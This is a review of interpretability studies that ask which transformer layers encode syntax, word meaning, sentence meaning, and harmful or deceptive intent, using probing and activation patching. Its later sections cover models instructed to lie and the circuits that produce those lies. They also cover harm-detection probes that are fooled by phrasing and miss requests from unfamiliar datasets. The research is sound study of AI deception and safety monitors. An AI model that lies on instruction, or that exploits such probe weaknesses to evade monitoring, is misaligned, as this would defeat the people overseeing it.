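The correction moved many of the peaks. In the study's five encoder models, the last fifth of the layers contained 29.7 percent of the best layers by plain *R*² but only 7.4 percent by selectivity. However, the scores on shuffled labels ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. (*R*² is negative when a probe does worse than always guessing the average.) Subtracting these negative scores raised the results most at layers where probes trained on shuffled labels did worst. A control can therefore shift a curve for reasons that have little to do with memorised words.

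Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is a different control, and it can shift the peak to an earlier layer. In Jawahar and colleagues' study, probes were most accurate at identifying whether the object was singular or plural at layer 7 of 12, but their advantage over the untrained network was largest at layer 1 (26.3 points, compared with 21.1 at layer 7).

Results also depend on the probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a rule it can learn. The vectors of an early layer together identify the prompt, so a powerful enough probe could work out the text's meaning from layer 1 by doing the rest of the model's computation itself. Its performance would be high and nearly the same at every layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff use linear probes for this reason, though these can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. The same trade-off affects probes for harmful or deceptive intent.

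Results also depend on which vectors the probe receives. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether linear probes could recover a drug's class from Llama-based models. The probes were nearly perfect on the sum of the vectors across the drug-group phrase but much worse on individual token vectors. A researcher who had tried only single tokens might have concluded that the probed layers held little information about the class.

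### Syntax in early layers

An experiment on syntax has to keep the words the same while the structure changes. Modern Greek makes this possible because its case endings show who did what, so the verb can come before or after the subject without changing the meaning. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) generated 128 sentences in which the subject of a relative clause came before its verb (the usual order) or after it. They ran the sentences through Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek-English decoder with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

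Probes distinguished the two orders better than chance from the early layers onward. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the final layers. In a control test on the part of the sentence before the relative clause, which is identical in both versions, the probes failed at every layer. The general pattern was the same with an expanded set of 1,024 sentences and in two related models.

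The probes were unusually simple, receiving only four numbers per layer rather than the full activations. These were the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (the last two describe a distribution's shape). Success with so little input suggests that the difference between the two word orders affects early-layer activations broadly. Whether that difference is syntactic is less clear. The sentences came from templates, so the probes might have detected only whether a verb or a noun came first, without anything about subjects and objects.

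Zacharopoulos and colleagues, who were mainly interested in later layers, trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on the earlier ones. On a group of early layers, it labelled 99.3 percent of the unusual sentences as having the usual order. They argue that late layers convert the information to a new format that favours the usual order, based on this result and on the weights of the layer-by-layer probes, which changed sign around layer 22. But the same probe also gave that label to 98.0 percent of the sentences with the usual order, so it was labelling almost everything alike. Whatever the explanation, a probe trained at one depth can fail at another even when a new probe would succeed there, so early layers need their own probes.

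Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, measured how unusual a word's activation was compared with activations from ordinary text, and looked for the layer at which an error began to stand out. Grammatical errors stood out at earlier layers than errors of meaning. In the lowest layers, the measure mostly picked out rare words. These results fit the weak claim. Because Li didn't train a probe on labelled examples, the evidence that syntax comes before semantics doesn't depend on how well a classifier learns.

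*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Among 56 probing studies that named a best location for syntactic information, most named the middle layers. But those studies usually describe the information as stronger there than elsewhere, and seldom as absent from other layers. They also differed in where they drew the line between "middle" and "upper" layers.

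BERT alone accounts for 30 percent of the results in the review, and BERT and its variants together account for 58 percent. English is the only language studied in 69 percent of the articles. Conclusions about current decoders that rely on this literature are therefore based partly on results from an older encoder tested on English.

Graichen and colleagues also question what successful probing shows. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent recovered syntactic information, with little difference between easy and hard constructions. The models' performance did differ between constructions, so a good probe score is a poor guide to how well a model uses the information. Only 19 percent of the research used interventions.

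### The meaning of words

Ambiguous words are a cleaner test than tense of whether early layers encode meaning, because their spelling gives no clue to the sense. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that if a layer separates the electrical, ocean and banking senses of "current", the separation must come from the context.

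Marques and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Liu and colleagues tested how well the vectors from each of Llama-2's 32 layers show whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They measured the angle between the word's two vectors, after correcting for the tendency of all a model's vectors to point in similar directions. Information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8, within the first third of the model. In encoders such as BERT, later layers are typically more informative, so findings about depth in BERT may not hold for Llama.

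A second measurement, on a larger Llama-2 model, gave a similar result. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses a score that is lower where a model separates a word's senses more strongly. In the 40-layer Llama-2-13B, the score fell from 0.911 at layer 0 to 0.406 at layer 5 and 0.262 at layer 10, then rose to 0.476 at layer 20. Of the five depths tested, separation was strongest at layer 10, in the first third of the model. In the 36-layer Pythia-12B, the score was lowest slightly later, at layer 15, though it was nearly as low at layer 10.

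Scott and colleagues found a later peak in three decoders, where the two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers. However, a separation in any of these measurements doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors encode a sense. Different senses occur with different neighbouring words, so two vectors for "bank" might separate because only one has absorbed information from the word "money".

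The object-property study in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) avoids this difficulty because its texts have almost no context. Bogdan gave the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B phrases such as "An apple" and trained classifiers to predict properties that people had listed for 300 objects, such as whether the object is edible. The classifiers did best at layers 2 to 7.

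Each classifier was tested on objects that were not in its training set, so memorising words would not have helped. It could succeed only if the vectors of objects that share a property have something in common, such as a direction shared by edible things. Spelling is an unlikely explanation, since "apple" and "bread" are spelled quite differently.

Accuracy rose after the first layer's input, the bare token vectors. Bogdan suggests the first layers may have to join the pieces of words that the model splits into several tokens. In two of three brief grammar tests, accuracy peaked at about the same depth as for the object properties, at layers 3 to 5 for past, present and future tense and at layers 3 and 4 for errors such as "I are". In the third, which tested simple against perfect tense, accuracy kept rising until layer 14. Bogdan regarded the grammar results as inconclusive, and they give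 little support to the idea that this model finishes processing syntax before it represents what words mean.

Tikhomirova and Wulff cover far more features and models. They trained linear probes on every layer of ten models to predict 58 measures of words, most of them from ratings and experiments with people. Five of the models were encoders with 24 layers each, and five were decoders with 24 to 64 layers. They obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", and as an average over 50 sentences from the web.

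With the averaged vectors, features appeared in roughly the same order across the layers of each model. Word frequency and similar measures appeared early, while concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning appeared later. The rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. This is good evidence that the weak claim holds in models much more recent than BERT.

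It is compatible with a great deal of meaning in early layers, however. To place a feature, Tikhomirova and Wulff first subtract the selectivity at its worst layer and then average over the rest:

depth of a feature = sum of (relative layer × selectivity above the worst layer) / sum of (selectivity above the worst layer)

If a feature has a selectivity of 0.50 at its worst layer and 0.60 at its best, only the 0.10 difference affects the depth assigned to it. Such a feature could count as late even though every layer encodes most of it. With vectors taken from sentences, selectivity stayed at 80 to 90 percent of its peak through large parts of the networks.

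How the vectors were obtained mattered about as much as which model was used. Taking them from sentences rather than isolated words raised selectivity for every feature, by a median of 0.112. Isolated words also gave later peaks and steeper curves. A study that used only isolated words could therefore report that meaning appears late in a model, even if it would appear early when the same model read sentences. The exact layers in Bogdan's results deserve the same caution, because "An apple" is close to an isolated word.

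If "encode" means that a simple probe can decode the feature, the claim that early layers encode only surface features is false for lexical meaning. Object properties are the clearest case, because the probes had to generalise to new words and did best in the first quarter of the model. Some decoder models also begin to adjust an ambiguous word's meaning to its context within the first third. Both findings are compatible with the observation that frequency and other properties of word use tend to peak even earlier.

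### The meaning of sentences

A sentence's meaning depends on how its words fit together, so probes that succeed on single words may not succeed on whole sentences. Of the tasks Jawahar and colleagues tested, two most require comparing parts of a sentence: spotting a noun or verb that has been replaced with a random one, and spotting clauses in the wrong order. Probes on layer 1 of BERT-base scored 49.9 and 53.9 percent on these tasks. At layer 4, the last layer in the first third, they scored 59.0 and 58.1 percent, both about 8 points better than an untrained network. Some information was therefore available early, but much less than in the layers where scores peaked, at 65.2 and 78.7 percent.

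Bogdan found a similar progression in Llama-3.2-3B. Classifiers detected relations between two things best at layers 8 to 12 of 28, and four-part analogies best at layers 10 to 15. In the best-controlled test, a classifier had to identify whether an animal would eat the food it was paired with, as in "A leaf and a deer". It was trained on plant-eaters and tested on meat-eaters, or the reverse. Every food that had been a correct match became an incorrect one, so the classifier could not succeed by learning which foods usually go with "yes". It did best at layer 10, just past the first third of the model.

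In the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each peaked twice, first at layers 12 to 16, within the first third, and again at layers 25 to 33, with a marked dip between. A steady progression from words to sentences doesn't fit this model well. Bogdan offers possible explanations for the two peaks but calls them speculation.

Bogdan also added about 100 words of unrelated text after each phrase and probed the last word. Classifiers could still recover the phrase's meaning there, but they worked best at deeper layers. Simple information about a single object can therefore look like a late feature just because the model has to move it across a long stretch of text.

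*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a layer represents two differently worded sentences as alike when they mean the same thing, which none of the tests above checks. It uses triplets made up of an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. For "My bat house is done", the paraphrase might be "I've finished building the shelter for bats" and the distractor "My doll's house is done". A layer passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its vector for the distractor.

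Overlap in wording caused errors throughout the layers of the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. The models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in the later layers, where they still made many errors on the harder of the two test sets, which changes attributes and relations as well as objects. Models trained to judge similarity of meaning were nearly perfect on the easier set but still struggled when only a colour, a size or the roles of subject and object had changed. Surface features thus persist in late layers, which counts against any account in which meaning replaces wording.

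Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. These were most accurate in the earliest layers, as the received view predicts. Accuracy then fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the end.

Scores on several semantic benchmarks, including classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, also dipped at 40 to 60 percent of the way through the model, where the token is hardest to read. They rose from the early to the middle layers before the dip and recovered near the top. Clustering and reranking benchmarks showed no such dip, so it may depend on how one measures meaning. The dip also lies at a different depth from the one in Bogdan's 80-layer model, which falls roughly between 20 and 30 percent.

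Errors due to shared wording were most common in the same middle layers where the probes had the most trouble identifying tokens. These results can be consistent because distance depends on every direction in the vector, while a probe can pick out the few that help it. An early layer could therefore fail the triplet test and still contain a direction that distinguishes the paraphrase from the distractor. The test shows that wording dominates similarity in early layers, but it doesn't show that meaning is missing from them.

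The evidence on sentence meaning therefore favours the weak claim, except where the curves dip. Probes can recover some relations between words from early layers, and in one large decoder, probe performance on these relations first peaks within the first third of the layers. None of these studies shows an early layer that reliably groups sentences by meaning when their wording suggests a different grouping.

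## Whether probes find harmful and deceptive intent in early layers

Intent is harder than word meaning to separate from wording. Researchers usually take harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, which differ in vocabulary, length and phrasing as well as purpose. A probe can use any of these differences to tell the datasets apart, and early layers are where wording is easiest to decode. High probe accuracy in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer encodes intent, unless the study rules out wording as the explanation.

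### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, gave language models harmful requests from three published test sets and harmless questions written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. To tell the two apart, they trained two classifiers on the last token's vector at every layer, one linear and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer of 100 units. Accuracy was close to guessing before the first layer, neared 80 percent after it and passed 95 percent within a few more layers.

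Base models, which have only learned to predict text, gave about the same results as chat models, which were also trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models pick up ethical concepts while learning to predict text, and that their early layers distinguish ethical requests from unethical ones.

Their exact figures by layer are for a related task with three classes: harmless questions, openly harmful requests and harmful requests in disguise. A guess would be right a third of the time. Both models below have 32 layers, numbered from 0, and the accuracies are in percent:

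| Model and classifier | Before layer 0 | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, linear | 31.3 | 85.3 | 90.9 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.3 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, small network | 32.9 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1, linear | 31.3 | 39.1 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 98.2 | 99.8 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1, small network | 32.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |

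The classifiers score low before layer 0 because every prompt in the chat format ends with the same token. The last vector therefore starts out identical for every request, and no classifier could do better than guessing. Identical inputs also give a classifier nothing to overfit to, so these low scores do not prove that the classifiers cannot overfit, as Zhou and colleagues claim they do.

A simple explanation for the jump at layer 0 is that attention there gives the last position a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens, whose vectors don't yet reflect their context. The result is close to a weighted count of the words in the prompt. In Mistral, the small network reached 97.8 percent using only this layer, which suggests that vocabulary alone is nearly enough to tell the three classes apart.

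A check in the paper's appendix supports this. Zhou and colleagues trained the classifiers to tell GPT-4's harmless questions from Claude's. The topics were very similar, yet accuracy averaged 94 to 97 percent across layers, depending on the model and set-up. Claude's questions were longer, at about 14 tokens to GPT-4's 10, but Zhou and colleagues could not confirm that length explained the high accuracy. With random labels, accuracy stayed below 68 percent, so the classifiers were not just memorising examples.

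This check undermines the main result. The harmful requests and the harmless questions also came from different sources, so a classifier could have separated them by source without detecting harm. That would explain why base and chat models gave such similar results, since both receive the same words.

### Harmless rewrites of harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether such probes detect harm. They trained classifiers on the last token's vector, mostly in the last layer, and these were over 98 percent accurate on new requests from the same collections. A classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences was usually above 95 percent accurate.

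They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these rewrites as harmless, but across three models and four collections, the probes did so for only 8 to 37 percent of them.

Finally, GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer had the form of the harmful requests. Most of the probes' accuracy came back. These are the results for one collection, AdvBench, with Alpaca as the source of harmless training examples:

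| Model | Accuracy on original requests | Rewrites called harmless | Reworded rewrites called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The content was harmless in both versions, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Single words caused others. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

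The probes also missed harmful requests in unfamiliar collections. One probe on Gemma-3-27b-it was 99.4 percent accurate on its own collections but flagged none of the harmful requests in another collection, HarmBench. It flagged about 10 percent of the harmless requests in a third collection, so a high threshold for flagging doesn't fully explain the misses.

Probes on early layers did slightly worse than probes on later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes on the first, middle and last layers were 97.9, 99.6 and 99.5 percent accurate on familiar datasets. They recognised 23.3, 31.7 and 41.7 percent of harmful requests from an unfamiliar dataset. The first layer also had the worst results in the other two models that Wang and colleagues compared this way.

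This failure does not show that the first layer encodes only wording, because probes on the last layer failed the same test even though the models could recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether requests were safe, they answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time. The training data explain the failure better. Phrasing and harm went together in every training example, so a probe could score nearly perfectly by relying on phrasing alone. To find out whether a layer also encodes harm, a researcher would have to include harmless rewrites in the training set, so that phrasing no longer predicted harm.

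### What would count as decoding intent

A probe should recognise an intent in wording that was absent from its training set, as in Kwon's test of a sender's intent. Tests should also vary phrasing and intent independently, for example by including harmful and harmless requests with the same form.

The texts should also end in the same words, as Kwon's messages and the two bat-house messages do, so that any difference between the final vectors comes from earlier in the text. The earlier phrasing has to vary as well, because that difference may only reflect a word such as "kind" that attention copied to the last position.

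Finally, the probe should clearly outperform a classifier that is trained and tested on the same texts but uses only word counts. Different phrasings of an intent often share words, and this baseline measures how well those words alone predict the intent. If the baseline scores 95 percent, the probe can score at most 5 points higher, so it is hard to tell whether the probe detects anything more.

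A claim about early layers also needs results from early layers alone. Zhou and colleagues matched only the final token and used neither held-out phrasings nor a word-count baseline. Wang and colleagues used the baseline and a strong test of phrasing, but their probes failed the phrasing test.

### Harmfulness across the layers

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured how harmful prompts diverge from harmless ones as they pass through a model. For each layer, they found the direction that best separates the two groups, taking into account how much prompts vary within each group. They then computed the cosine of the angle between this direction, *v*, and a prompt's last-token vector, *h*:

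projection(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ) · *v*(ℓ) / (|*h*(ℓ)| |*v*(ℓ)|)

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the projections of harmful prompts stayed near 0 until about layer 8 of 32, then rose steadily to about 0.4 or more in the late layers. The projections of harmless prompts averaged close to 0 throughout. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the rise to early layers encoding surface form and later layers inferring intent.

However, their theoretical argument assumes, rather than shows, that harmful intent is "primarily encoded in later transformer layers". In support, they cite the 2019 BERT studies, among others, and report that the average projection of harmful prompts rises from layer 8 to layer 32. But a small projection in an early layer doesn't show that harmful prompts are hard to distinguish from harmless ones there, because a probe can scale up a small but consistent difference.

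A better test is how well a classifier does with projections from only some of the layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt report this for three 32-layer models, using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

| Directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all layers | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Learned, layers 1–10 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Learned, layers 11–21 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
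| Learned, layers 22–32 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Learned, all layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The first ten layers score within 5 points of the middle layers, so the two groups already differ in the early layers, which fits the weak claim. But random directions score 77 to 80, and learned directions from the early layers score only about 3 points higher. The comparison isn't quite fair to the early layers, since the random directions came from all 32 layers and the learned ones from ten.

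The early difference is also stable. At layer 4, directions from different random training splits had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in all four models tested. Some of this agreement is expected because any two training sets shared most of their prompts. A consistent difference in wording would also produce a stable direction, just as a difference in intent would.

The account that models process a prompt's wording before its intent fits the data least well on when harm first becomes detectable. Mohammad and Bayazıt define a prompt's onset layer as the first at which its projection passes a fixed threshold. Disguised harmful requests had an earlier average onset than direct ones, at layer 7.4 versus 14.2 in Llama and 5.9 versus 13.1 in OLMo2, whereas the account predicts that direct requests would pass the threshold first. One possible reason for the earlier onset is that disguised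 requests tend to have a distinctive style, which a probe can detect without detecting the writer's intent.

Mohammad and Bayazıt partly controlled for wording. When they trained their classifier on a different collection, its HarmBench score for Llama fell from 97.6 to 84.9, a much smaller drop than Wang and colleagues found. For OLMo2, its score on disguised requests fell only from 98.4 to 95.7 when they kept just the requests that shared few word pairs with the training data. These results suggest that the classifier relies on more than familiar phrases. But it used all 32 layers, and they didn't compare it with a word-count baseline, so this doesn't show that the first ten layers encode intent.

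### Instructions to deceive

An instruction to lie gives the model itself an aim, which is different from recognising a user's harmful aim. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest and answer correctly, another told it to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, and a neutral prompt did neither. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly followed the instructions, labelling 97 percent of simple statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10 percent under the deceptive one.

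Long and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token before the answer. These are accuracies in percent, at selected layers of Llama's 32, for a type of probe that allows for whether a statement contains "not":

| Prompt | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50.2 | 52.9 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Neutral | 50.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 69.8 | 82.3 | 85.6 |
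| Deceptive | 50.1 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 69.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 |

Up to layer 8, these probes did little better than guessing, which would score 50 percent. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which has 42 layers, accuracy was still below 55 percent at layer 14 and passed 80 percent at layer 21.

The probes predicted whether the answer would be "True" or "False", and a model can give either answer honestly or dishonestly. The curves therefore show when information about the answer becomes readable at the last position, not that deception appears in the middle layers. Wording is unlikely to explain the later success, because the cross-validation held out whole topics, and word counts from statements about chemical symbols are little help in judging statements about cities.

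A second analysis bears more directly on the instruction itself. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features, to compare the model's average state under different prompts. In Llama, the honest and deceptive states moved sharply apart between layers 10 and 16. Long and colleagues call these layers "early-to-mid", but almost all lie beyond the first third of the model.

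The neutral prompt is a partial control for the amount of changed text. It lacks seven words that the honest prompt contains, whereas the deceptive prompt mainly swaps three words for their opposites. Yet the neutral and honest states stayed close together at every layer, so the amount of changed text can't explain the shift. The particular words still could, because every deceptive prompt included "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". The study would have needed other ways of asking for a lie, such as "Give the opposite of the right answer", to separate the effect of the aim from the effect of those words.

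### The intentions of people in a story

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong et al., 2026) studies the intentions that a model attributes to characters. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to strike. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the platoon leader does and picks that building anyway. The model has to say how much responsibility or blame each person deserves. Linear probes predict five facts about each person, including whether they acted intentionally and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm.

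The probes covered every layer of five models with 16 to 36 layers. Accuracy generally rose from the early to the middle layers and then stayed high. Intention and duty were the easiest to decode, with accuracy close to 90 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Yu and colleagues controlled for wording more carefully than the other studies. For their constructed stories, they held out one type of scenario at a time, so a probe might be trained on traffic accidents and food allergies and then tested on drownings. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. They also trained a baseline classifier on only the sequences of three to five characters in each story, which is much like counting words. The probes beat this baseline across most layers in the three larger models, but not in the two smaller ones.

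The main analysis has a gap that affects the early layers most. The model first reasoned in writing, and the probe read its state just before it gave its judgment. If the model had written that the platoon leader "chose deliberately", an early layer could have carried the word "deliberately" forward without encoding anything about the story. The text baseline can't rule this out because it received only the story. The closing words also varied with the model's reasoning. The study supports the weak claim for attributed intention, but doesn't settle whether early layers encode intention or only the model's own words about it.

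Yu and colleagues also pushed the model's state along the probes' directions to see whether its judgments changed as theories of human blame predict. They tested 50 combinations of model, type of judgment and fact about the person. To pass, a combination had to show the predicted change on more than half of the questions, compared with no push and with two control directions. Six combinations passed at 20 percent of the way through the models, 33 at 60 percent, and 9 at the final layer. As Yu and colleagues point out, failing such a test doesn't mean that the information is absent, so the low count at 20 percent isn't strong evidence that early layers hold little of it. The count was also low at the final layer, even though the probes still did well in later layers.

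## Patching experiments in which early layers had little effect

Researchers who found little effect in early layers used very different patching setups. Some replaced whole activations, while others replaced only the outputs of certain components. Some patched one position and others patched many. The two runs used different prompts in some studies and different model weights in others.

### Patching between a base model and its tuned version

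A base model and its tuned version have the same number of layers and the same vector size, so a researcher can give both the same text and copy activations from one to the other.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this with the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. The donor was the instruction-tuned version and the recipient was the base version. Both processed 80 examples from an Anthropic dataset, each with a prompt, a response that human annotators preferred and one that they rejected. The output measure was the model's margin in favour of the preferred response:

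margin = log *p*(preferred response | prompt) − log *p*(rejected response | prompt)

Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations one layer at a time. Patching a middle layer raised the margin, while patching an early or late layer changed it little. Chaudhury concludes that alignment, here meaning the tendency to favour responses that people prefer, is "spatially localized" in the middle of the model.

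The more precise claim, that layer 8 is responsible, comes from a regression. For each example, Chaudhury measured the distance between the two models' activations at every layer and used the 16 distances to predict the effect of patching. The regression method, LASSO, sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero. Only layer 8 (counting from 0) had a nonzero coefficient (−0.18).

This is weak evidence against the other layers. The residual stream carries a difference at one layer on to the next, so distances at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, and LASSO often keeps one of several correlated predictors and drops the rest. The coefficient is also negative, so the patch helped less on examples where the models differed more at layer 8. Because each distance is a single number, it can't show what the activations encode.

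The patching result doesn't show what early layers represent either. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, point out that patching every position after a given layer is equivalent to running a hybrid model with the donor's weights up to that layer and the recipient's weights after it. If Chaudhury patched every position, the patch after layer 4 tested a model with five tuned layers followed by eleven base layers. A small effect would mean that tuning those five layers does little to change the base model's preferences.

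If tuning had not changed the first five layers, both models would compute identical vectors there, and the patching effect would be 0 whatever those vectors encoded. Patching between two models can therefore help locate where tuning changed the computation, but it can't detect what both models represent in the same way.

According to *Weight Patching* (2026), this kind of patching identifies where information starts to affect behaviour as the model runs, which may not be where training changed the weights. Sharma and Trivedi add that a researcher has to patch in both directions. If base activations make a tuned model behave like the base model, the change may lie in the replaced layers, or the later tuned layers may be unable to produce the new behaviour from base activations. To tell these apart, the researcher must also patch tuned activations into the base model and check whether the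 new behaviour appears. Some behaviours needed many more tuned layers to install than to remove. Sharma and Trivedi credit earlier uses of the method to Prakash and colleagues (2024), among others. Prakash and colleagues found that tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking entities in a text.

Chaudhury patched in both directions and found that base activations changed the tuned model's margin very little. This is hard to reconcile with the other results if the patches covered every position. After a patch at the last layer, only the recipient's output step remains, so the patch should transfer nearly the whole difference between the models in either direction. But late-layer patches from the tuned model had little effect on the base model, and patches from the base model had little effect on the tuned model at any layer. The paper doesn't specify which positions were patched,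 so the patches may have covered only some of them. Alternatively, the two models may have barely differed on this measure, in which case the rise in the middle layers would be an artifact of combining the models rather than a transfer of the tuned model's preferences.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the model was tuned, which matters because its subject is what preference training does. It calls the model "preference-tuned", says that it went through supervised fine-tuning, and labels it "DPO" in a figure. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate examples.

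The variance figures conflict too. Chaudhury writes that four components of the activations reproduce nearly the full effect while accounting for about 15 percent of the variance, but the accompanying table, which is for layer 9 rather than layer 8, gives a variance ratio of 0.986. A further test used donor activations from the tuned model's processing of preferred responses. The effects were positive "across layers", which doesn't fit well with a single layer being responsible. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one pair of models and part of one dataset.

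The choice of positions also matters in this kind of patching. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours. They then swapped the stored keys and values, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, between each base model and its tuned version. They used 43 to 150 prompts per behaviour and sampled 20 responses per prompt. Moving the tuned model's keys and values into the base model largely transferred habits such as always answering in German, but mostly did not transfer skills such as extracting data into a fixed format.

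Much of the effect came from a few positions, mainly in the system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) and among the template tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. For tendencies such as giving harmful advice, including the prompt's last token in the patch made a large difference. A patch that missed these positions could show no effect even though the prompt's activations carried the behaviour. Loos and Eberle exchanged all layers together, so their results don't separate early layers from late ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged activations one layer at a time and found effects in early layers.

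### Instructions to lie

Patching can also compare two runs of one model that differ in their instructions. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked the 80-layer LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true or false. The system prompt asked for honest answers in the donor run and wrong answers in the recipient run. They patched only the outputs of attention heads, five layers at a time, at the last 25 positions. They measured how often the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect one.

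Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy on statements of scientific fact from 2 to 63 percent. Campbell and colleagues then used 50 statements to find the 46 heads that mattered in those layers, and patching only these heads raised accuracy to 83 percent on the full set.

This early study of lying does not always fit the view that early layers do little, because layers 19 to 23 are about a quarter of the way through the model, within its first third. The null result applies at most to the layers before 19, and only to what the attention heads added at the last 25 positions. The system prompt, which contained the instruction to lie, was probably almost entirely outside that range.

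Campbell and colleagues also varied the number of positions while patching the same 46 heads. These are the model's accuracies in percent for two of their six topics:

| Positions patched | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| None (lying run) | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Last 1 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| Last 5 | 35.2 | 24.8 |
| Last 10 | 35.2 | 24.8 |
| Last 15 | 70.4 | 43.4 |
| Last 20 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
| Last 25 | 83.0 | 72.1 |
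| Honest run, unpatched | 96.2 | 98.4 |

Patching 25 positions gives an effect of 0.86 for scientific facts and 0.72 for companies, while patching only the last position gives 0.05 and 0. A researcher who had patched only the last position would have concluded that these heads had almost nothing to do with lying.

Campbell and colleagues' probes suggest another reason why patching earlier layers had little effect. They trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones using the output of each attention head at the last position. Before about layer 23, some probes trained on honest runs were about 90 percent accurate on lying runs. In later layers, the accuracy of many fell to as low as 10 percent, as if the model had reversed its representation of true and false. In the earlier layers, the model may have represented truth too similarly in the two runs for patching to matter.

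Campbell and colleagues also removed all linearly readable information about truth from the last 15 positions, again five layers at a time. Accuracy changed noticeably for only a few groups of layers, with the largest changes at layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. But information removed in an earlier layer could have reached those positions again from earlier positions, as Khan and colleagues suggested for the null results in early layers in Laya.

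Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, produces a lie. While the model answered prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?", they set the outputs of chosen components to zero or blocked attention between chosen tokens, without using a donor run. They scored the answers on a ten-point scale, with the highest scores for convincing lies, and averaged the results over 200 examples.

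They focused on the template tokens between the question and the model's answer, where the model seemed to work out its lie. These are the layers at which each intervention reduced lying most:

| Intervention | Layers |
|---|---|
| Stop the template tokens from attending to the subject ("Australia") | Around 10 |
| Stop the template tokens from attending to the instruction ("lie") | Around 11–12 |
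| Set attention output at the last token to zero | Around 13 |
| Set multilayer perceptrons at the template tokens to zero | 1–15, especially around 2 |

The attention results show when information moves between tokens. Information about the subject reaches the template tokens around layer 10, the instruction reaches them shortly afterwards, and the result reaches the last token around layer 13. Blocking attention to "lie" in layers 1 to 5 has little effect if the instruction doesn't reach the template tokens until later. As in the four-layer example, this small effect doesn't show when the vector at "lie" comes to represent an aim to deceive rather than just the word, because blocking attention doesn't change that vector.

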